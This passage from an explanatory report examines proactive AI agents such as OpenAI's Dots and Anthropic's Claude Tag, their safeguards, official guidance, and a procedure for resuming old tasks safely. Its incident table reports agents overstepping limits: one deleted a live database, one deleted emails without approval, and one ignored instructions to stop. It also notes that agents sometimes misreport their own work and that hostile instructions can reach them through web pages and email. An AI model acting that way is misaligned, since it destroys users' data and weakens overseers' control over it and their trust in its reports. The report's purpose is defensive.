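None of the cases is known to involve an agent resuming abandoned work or a conflict between two agents. Such failures may be rare so far, since products that look for dropped tasks are only months old. They may also be harder to recognise, because a person who has forgotten a task is unlikely to watch for mistakes in it. The public cases are therefore better evidence about missing context and excessive access than about the other two risks.

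| Case | Did the agent start the action itself? | Was its context outdated or missing? | Was its access too broad? | Did another agent take part? | What limited the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | It chose the deletion during an assigned task | Probably missing: which environment used the volume | Yes, a token for managing domains could delete live data | None reported | Railway recovered the data |
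| OpenClaw emails | It began deleting without the approval it needed | Missing, by Yue's account: the instruction to wait | Yes, it could delete before Yue approved | None reported | Yue shut down the processes; final loss unknown |
| Television edit | Unknown; TV4 denies that AI was the cause | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Raw footage survived |
| Dot opening a browser | Yes, according to the user | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
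| Grok Bot's data requests | Yes, by design | Unknown why instructions to stop failed | Unknown; the accounts were connected, but users did not expect the checks | None reported | A separate log revealed the requests; what the agent read is unknown |
| Muse tokens | No, researchers exploited weaknesses | Does not apply | Unknown for the test machines; the Mac token controlled the agent | None reported | Meta fixed both flaws; whether it revoked the test tokens is unknown |

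## Safeguards in current products and a safe way to resume a task

In several of the incidents, something outside the agent limited the damage, such as a provider's off-site copy or a separate log. OpenAI and Anthropic have also built limits into Dots and Claude Tag. Their documentation is good evidence that these limits are supposed to exist, but weaker evidence that they work.

### What a Dot may do without a request

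A Dot can do what OpenAI calls proactive research when a user hasn't asked for anything. According to OpenAI's help pages, as quoted by Search Engine Journal, it can read permitted sources and save private notes. Its research tools cannot directly send messages to other people, change content through plugins (connections to other apps) or control a browser or computer. Users can write Custom Rules to adjust what a Dot does independently, but neither those rules nor the Dot can remove the limits on research.

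This is probably the strongest safeguard that OpenAI documents for Dots, because it doesn't depend on the model's judgement. If a Dot wrongly concludes that a supplier's account needs closing, none of its research tools can close it.

The limit applies to the tools but not to later use of the notes. A Dot might save a guess such as "supplier account still needs closing" on Monday and rely on it on Thursday, while doing assigned work with tools that can act. OpenAI's ordinary rules for actions would apply on Thursday, but by then the guess may look like an established fact. Another risk is that web pages, emails and documents may contain malicious instructions, which OpenAI acknowledges, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI presenta dots, agentes de ChatGPT que trabajan entre conversaciones*.

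Scheduled checks follow different rules from proactive research. ChatGPT can also start an automation when something changes in a connected app, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). Scheduled checks and these automations can both begin weeks after the user's last message, so users should not assume that everything running overnight is read-only.

### Approvals and steps reserved for the user

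Dots have built-in rules about when to act alone and when to ask, and users can add their own. Some steps are reserved for the user, and Diario TI gives changing passwords and transferring money between financial accounts as examples. Reserving a step is a stronger safeguard than asking for approval, because there is no prompt for a tired person to click through. But neither example covers closing a supplier's account, which could cost more than many transfers.

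ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment feature, requires a fingerprint or face scan for each purchase, according to Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026). The shop receives a substitute for the card number. The scan prevents a Dot from treating one approved Wallet purchase as permission for the next. However, Tom's Guide's *7 rules you should give your ChatGPT Dot before letting it loose* reports that a Dot can also make approved purchases with cards saved on shops' websites, so Wallet's check does not cover every way of paying.

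In December, OpenAI said that Dots had become less likely to ask for permission the user had already given, while still checking before important actions. Fewer repeated prompts should make it easier for users to take the remaining ones seriously. But a Dot could apply an old permission to something the user never considered.

A separate system called Auto-review also examines some of a Dot's actions before they happen. The nearest published figures come from Codex, which has a feature of the same name. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and needs approval to go beyond it. OpenAI gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from its own use:

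| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| Denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

With manual approval, Codex would have interrupted people 720 times instead of 3, but the snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes or whether any of the unreviewed actions did harm. Codex is also easier to contain than a Dot, because no sandbox can contain an email to a supplier once the agent has sent it.

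Auto-review reviews only actions that already need approval, so a broad rule allowing commands can exempt an action from review. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises developers to allow a precise command, such as one that runs a project's tests, rather than every command that starts Python.

### Connections and memories that outlast their purpose

Plugin permissions apply across Dots, ordinary ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and Codex. If someone connected an email account in spring to find one receipt, a Dot they create in autumn may also have access to it. Users don't have to connect each app four times, but access they granted for one purpose is reused for another. The limits of the original connection still apply, but they weren't chosen with an always-on agent in mind. Anyone creating a Dot should first review their existing connections and remove those it doesn't need.

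Removing a connection stops new access, but the Dot keeps what it has already saved. Users can't view or edit its individual memories. Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users* reports that in December users could ask a Dot not to use certain information, but had to delete the whole Dot to clear its context. Deleting the Dot doesn't remove files, Codex threads and ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI stores separately.

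This is the weakest part of the design for handling stale context. Suppose a Dot has saved the plan to close the supplier's account. The owner can tell it that the firm has postponed the switch, but can't look at its saved records to check that the old plan is gone. The experiments on outdated memories give little reason to rely on a correction when the old version is still stored.

Some other controls are easier to check. A Dot's access to the user's own computer is off by default, and administrators of Enterprise workspaces can separately disable its cloud browser, network access and cloud computer. A new activity view shows what a Dot is doing, what it is watching and what it has finished, and lets the user stop tasks. This view could have helped in a case like Grok Bot's if it lists every background check. Because the product itself produces this record, an organisation with sensitive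 data would want a second log from the systems the agent connects to.

### Identities, memory and limits in Claude Tag

In channels, Claude Tag's main safeguards are its own accounts and the limits an administrator sets on them. The administrator can grant access to all of Slack, one workspace or a single channel. Narrow access reduces the damage a mistaken task can do, but an administrator in a hurry can grant the same connection everywhere.

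Anthropic suggests asking Claude what it can access from a channel. This is convenient, but agents sometimes misreport their own work, so it is better to check the administrator's settings before any important task.

Changes to connectors and web domain rules take effect at the next request, even in a running thread, but custom instructions stay as they were when the thread began. An administrator who wants to stop Claude from closing supplier accounts tonight should restrict the connector, because a new instruction not to close accounts would not affect existing threads.

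Claude Tag's memory is more open to correction than a Dot's. Anyone in a channel can ask what Claude remembers about it, and can correct or remove entries. This helps only if somebody thinks to look, and a colleague who misremembers the plan can also replace an accurate note with a wrong one. In a private channel, Claude can read workspace-wide notes but can't add to them, which helps keep private matters out of shared memory.

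Claude also replaces the session that handles a channel's top-level messages after about an hour without activity, or once the session is about a day old and the channel is quiet. This discards some old context but keeps the channel's notes and history. A thread's session can continue as long as people use the thread.

Coordination with other companies' agents gets less support. When someone mentions Claude partway through a Slack thread, Claude receives only a window of the messages, without replies from other bots. If another agent had written "I am closing this account" two messages earlier, that window would not include the message. A Slack thread is therefore a poor place for agents to record who is working on what.

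When Claude posts outside the conversation where someone asked for the work, it adds a line showing where the message came from. If the request was made in a thread, the line names the person who last addressed Claude there. This shows readers whom to contact, but not necessarily who decided on the work, because the person named may have asked only for a small change to somebody else's task.

Owners of the organisation's account have an Activity page that lists scheduled work, memory files and network events, but not the individual messages people send to Claude. To reconstruct a mistaken closure, an investigator would have to combine that page with the Slack thread and the supplier system's log.

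Channel threads have a Stop button, but private messages don't. When someone presses it, Claude posts a line naming them. Deleting a thread's first message also closes the session, but anything Claude has already posted or sent to a code repository remains. For programming tasks, Claude usually produces a draft pull request, which a person can discard before it affects the product. Email and account changes need a similar draft stage.

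Anthropic's documentation explains these controls clearly but reports no test of them. The closest evidence comes from experiments on similar systems. In those experiments, permissions limited to the task blocked later misuse, and a shared memory service sometimes returned notes from the wrong group.

### What official bodies recommend

Official guidance recommends many of the same controls. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which proposes a project on how organisations should identify agents, authorise them and keep trustworthy logs of their actions. NIST asked the public for answers to unsettled questions, including how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

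Older NIST texts cover expiring access and shutdown in general terms. *Zero Trust Architecture*, from 2020, recommends granting access to each resource one session at a time. The *AI Risk Management Framework*, from 2023, calls for ways to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use, and for making specific people clearly responsible for doing so. It also recommends a process for retiring systems safely. Most organisations in the Cloud Security Alliance survey lacked such a process for their agents.

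OWASP, a nonprofit organisation known for its lists of software security risks, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The list includes abuse of identity and privileges, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents and cascading failures. OWASP also recommends "least agency", which means giving an agent no more autonomy than its task needs. The list focuses on security, so it treats memory mainly as something an attacker might corrupt. Checking for tampering would not catch errors in a note that an honest colleague wrote three weeks ago.

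In the same month, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued that language models cannot reliably separate instructions from data. It advised designers to limit the consequences with conventional safeguards outside the model, such as read-only tools.

Singapore has published two frameworks specifically for agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority released one of them, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. It asks organisations to limit an agent's tools, data and autonomy in advance and to make specific people accountable for the agent. It also recommends human approval before significant steps, such as irreversible actions, and warns that people may come to trust the agent too readily.

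The other, the *Agentic Risk and Capability Framework* from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, is more useful for examining a single task. It traces risks to an agent's components, design and capabilities, then links them to controls. In the supplier example, the risky component is a memory that holds an old note. The design may let several agents change the same account without a shared record of who is working on it. The relevant capabilities are changing the account and writing to people outside the firm. An agent that can only read the supplier's file would need far fewer controls.

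### Resuming the supplier task

Consider again the three-week-old note to close a supplier's account, which an agent finds after the firm has postponed its switch to a new supplier. A cautious procedure would have nine steps:

1. Find the task's owner. The agent checks who asked for the closure and whether that person still manages purchasing. If the task has no owner, the agent reports the note to whoever manages the agent, and stops.
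2. Write down each assumption behind the task, with the date of the evidence for it and any deadline.
3. Check each assumption in the system where the information originates, and look for evidence against it. A summary in the agent's memory does not count.
4. Look for another agent or person already working on the account, then record a claim. The claim should cover the account itself, because "close the account" and "renegotiate the contract" would look like separate tasks. It should also expire.
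5. Request permission for one action on this account, valid for a short time and only for the version of the record that the agent has just read.
6. Choose the step that is easiest to reverse. Here the agent would suspend the account, with a date by which somebody must restore or close it.
7. Store a unique key for the action with the task, and use the same key for every retry. The supplier system should reject the request if the record has changed since the agent read it.
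8. Read the account again to confirm the suspension, and check that it has not blocked an order.
9. Tell the owner what changed, what the agent checked and how to reverse the change. Then release the claim and the permission, and update the old note.

The list of assumptions might look like this:

| Assumption | Date of the evidence | Where to check it now |
|---|---|---|
| The new supplier has taken over deliveries | Three weeks ago | Recent delivery records |
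| The old supplier has no open orders | Three weeks ago | The order system |
| The firm can close the account without a penalty | Last year | The current contract |
| The purchasing manager still wants to close it | Three weeks ago | The manager |

In this case, the delivery records show that the old supplier delivered on Tuesday and the new one has never delivered anything. The agent asks the manager whether the switch is complete and learns that the firm has postponed it until spring, so it leaves the account unchanged. It marks the note as out of date and records why, so that another run doesn't mistake the switch for a forgotten task next week.

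If the switch has finished, the agent continues. If it has to wait for permission, conditions may change in the meantime, so it has to repeat the checks when the answer arrives. For example, a manager might approve the suspension at nine and learn at noon that the new supplier's factory has flooded.

Software outside the model should enforce the claim, the permission, the key and the check for a changed record. If all nine steps exist only as instructions, summarising the agent's context could drop some of them. The model is better suited to working out what the task assumes and recognising when evidence conflicts.

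### Where the procedure could still fail

The agent can only check assumptions it recognises. It might confirm the deliveries, orders and contract without realising that the old supplier also stores the firm's moulds. Someone who had worked there for years might think of the moulds immediately, but they may never appear in the account.

The manager might also have cancelled the switch by phone an hour ago, too recently for delivery records to show it. Asking the manager would normally reveal this, but if the manager is away, a deputy may approve the suspension because the agent's message makes it look routine. The message should therefore include the evidence against the action and list the assumptions the agent could not confirm. It is better to ask "Has the switch to the new supplier finished?" than "May I suspend this account?" because the deputy cannot answer the first question without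 knowing whether the switch is complete.

Claims work only among agents that use the same list. A bookkeeper working directly in the supplier system, or an agent from another company, could change the account without seeing the claim. The system's own check for a changed record would catch a conflict within that record, but not an order that someone had just placed elsewhere.

Many business systems also lack the features needed to resume a task safely. A supplier system, for example, may have no way to suspend an account, recognise a repeated request or limit access to a single record. In that case, the agent should prepare the change and leave the final step to a person. Even a successful suspension may go wrong later if the owner ignores the report and the review date passes.

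### Undo, compensation and things already sent

Restoring an agent to an earlier saved state changes only what that state contains, such as its notes, files and place in the task. An email it sent will still be in the supplier's mailbox, and if it paid an invoice, the bank will still have a record and the payee may already have spent the money. Restoring the agent can also erase its own record of the payment and lead it to pay again, as happened in the small experiment. The log of outside actions therefore has to be stored where a restore won't change it.

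The "undo send" button in email programs only stops a message that has not yet left. Gmail, for example, holds a message for up to 30 seconds. An agent's outbox could also hold non-urgent messages for several hours, much as Railway now delays deletions.

Once an action has taken effect elsewhere, usually the only option left is to compensate for it with a new action that offsets it. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described this idea in *Sagas*, a 1987 paper about database operations that take too long to run as a single unit. They split such an operation into steps, such as T₁, T₂ and T₃, and give each step a compensating action, C₁, C₂ and C₃. If T₃ fails, the system runs C₂ and then C₁. This returns the records to an acceptable state, but it may not be the original one because other people could have used the records in the meantime.

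| Action | Possible compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending the account | Restore it | Orders missed in the meantime |
| Emailing the supplier | Send a correction | The supplier has read the message and may have acted on it |
| Paying an invoice | Ask for a refund | Fees, delay or a refusal |
| Emailing confidential prices | Ask the recipient to delete them | The recipient knows the prices |

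Compensation is possible only if someone notices the error and knows exactly what the agent did. The other party may also have to cooperate, and delay makes compensation harder because people begin to rely on the result. An apology sent after ten minutes may settle the matter, but after ten days the supplier may have given the firm's production slot to another customer.

An agent whose access ends with the task may be unable to restore the account it suspended, but letting it keep that access would bring back the problem of lingering permissions. It is safer to give the account's owner a working "restore" button, or to let the agent request a new permission that covers only the reversal.

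The sequence of steps can reduce the need for compensation. The agent should suspend the account, move any open order and verify both before it emails the supplier. If moving the order fails, the agent can restore the account without explaining anything to anyone outside the firm.

### When the precautions cost more than they save

Nine steps would be absurd for a reminder about a meeting. The earlier loss model can help decide how much checking a task deserves. With a 27.1% chance that the context has changed, closing the account without review had an expected loss of $13,550, and suspending it $271. Suppose that asking the manager takes five minutes and costs the firm $5. If the manager catches a share c of the errors, asking is worthwhile when:

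c × expected loss > $5

For asking first to be worthwhile, the manager needs to catch only about 2% of the errors for the suspension and 0.04% for the closure. But if the agent were drafting an internal reminder, and an error would waste $10 of somebody's time, the expected loss would be $2.71, so asking first would cost more than it could save.

These figures are for single questions. An agent that asks forty $5 questions a day costs $200 a day, and people will probably start to answer less carefully. Grouping minor questions into one daily message would help, as would letting the agent finish harmless preparation before it asks.

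Waiting also costs money. If keeping the supplier's account open costs $200 a month, a weekend's delay costs about $15. If the contract renews automatically on Saturday for another year, the same delay could cost thousands, so the agent should look for deadlines before it starts. It can then ask the owner on Thursday, before the renewal. The agent should still not treat silence as approval, since the owner may have good reasons to let the contract renew.

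Much of the appeal of a proactive agent is that the user doesn't have to think about the task. Every question takes away some of that benefit, and a firm that finds the questions tiresome may switch the checks off. OpenAI makes a version of this argument about Codex under the heading "Approval friction harms security". It is a good reason to remove prompts about harmless actions, but not prompts about actions that are damaging and hard to reverse.

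### Who is responsible for the approvals

Critics of approval settings argue that these settings move responsibility from the company that built the agent to the person who clicked "Allow". That responsibility can involve a lot of work. Tom's Guide recommends that users give a Dot seven rules before they start using it, including some that many people would expect an assistant to follow without being told. Under one rule, the Dot must show the full price, including recurring charges, before asking to buy anything, and must treat a budget as a limit, not an instruction to spend it. Under another, approval of one message does not cover future messages.

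Ordinary users are also badly placed to write such rules. They have to foresee the mistakes of a system whose memories they can't inspect and whose permissions they may have granted months earlier in another product. In Yan's experiment, people who set their own rules blocked fewer unwanted actions than people who were asked to approve each action or who left the decisions to a model.

Vendors can't make all the decisions either. OpenAI can't know whether a user wants to return a television, and Anthropic can't know whether a firm has changed its mind about a supplier. Asking the user is right when the user has the missing information. Asking is much harder to defend when the question is whether an API token could also be used to delete backups, or whether hostile text has influenced the agent.

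A fairer division of responsibility would have vendors provide safe defaults, narrow permissions, complete logs and a working stop control. The organisation using the agent would assign an owner to each task, limit the connections and retire agents it no longer needs. The user would be given the relevant facts and decide what they want done. Auto-review and the read-only research mode improve on asking the user about everything because they move some of the work back to the vendor.

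Engadget reports that each Wallet approval creates a record of the purchase that could help resolve disputes. The same record might make it harder for a user to argue that the agent misdescribed what they were buying, so it should include what the agent showed the user as well as the fact that the user approved.

People affected by an agent they don't use never see its approval prompts. A supplier who receives a mistaken closure notice, for example, did not choose the agent's settings but has to deal with the result. Some businesses, including Delta, United Airlines and Amazon, have responded by refusing to deal with purchasing agents, although Engadget suspects that Amazon's motive is partly competitive. A user's approval can authorize an agent to act on that user's behalf, but if the approval was a mistake, the firm still owes the supplier a correction.
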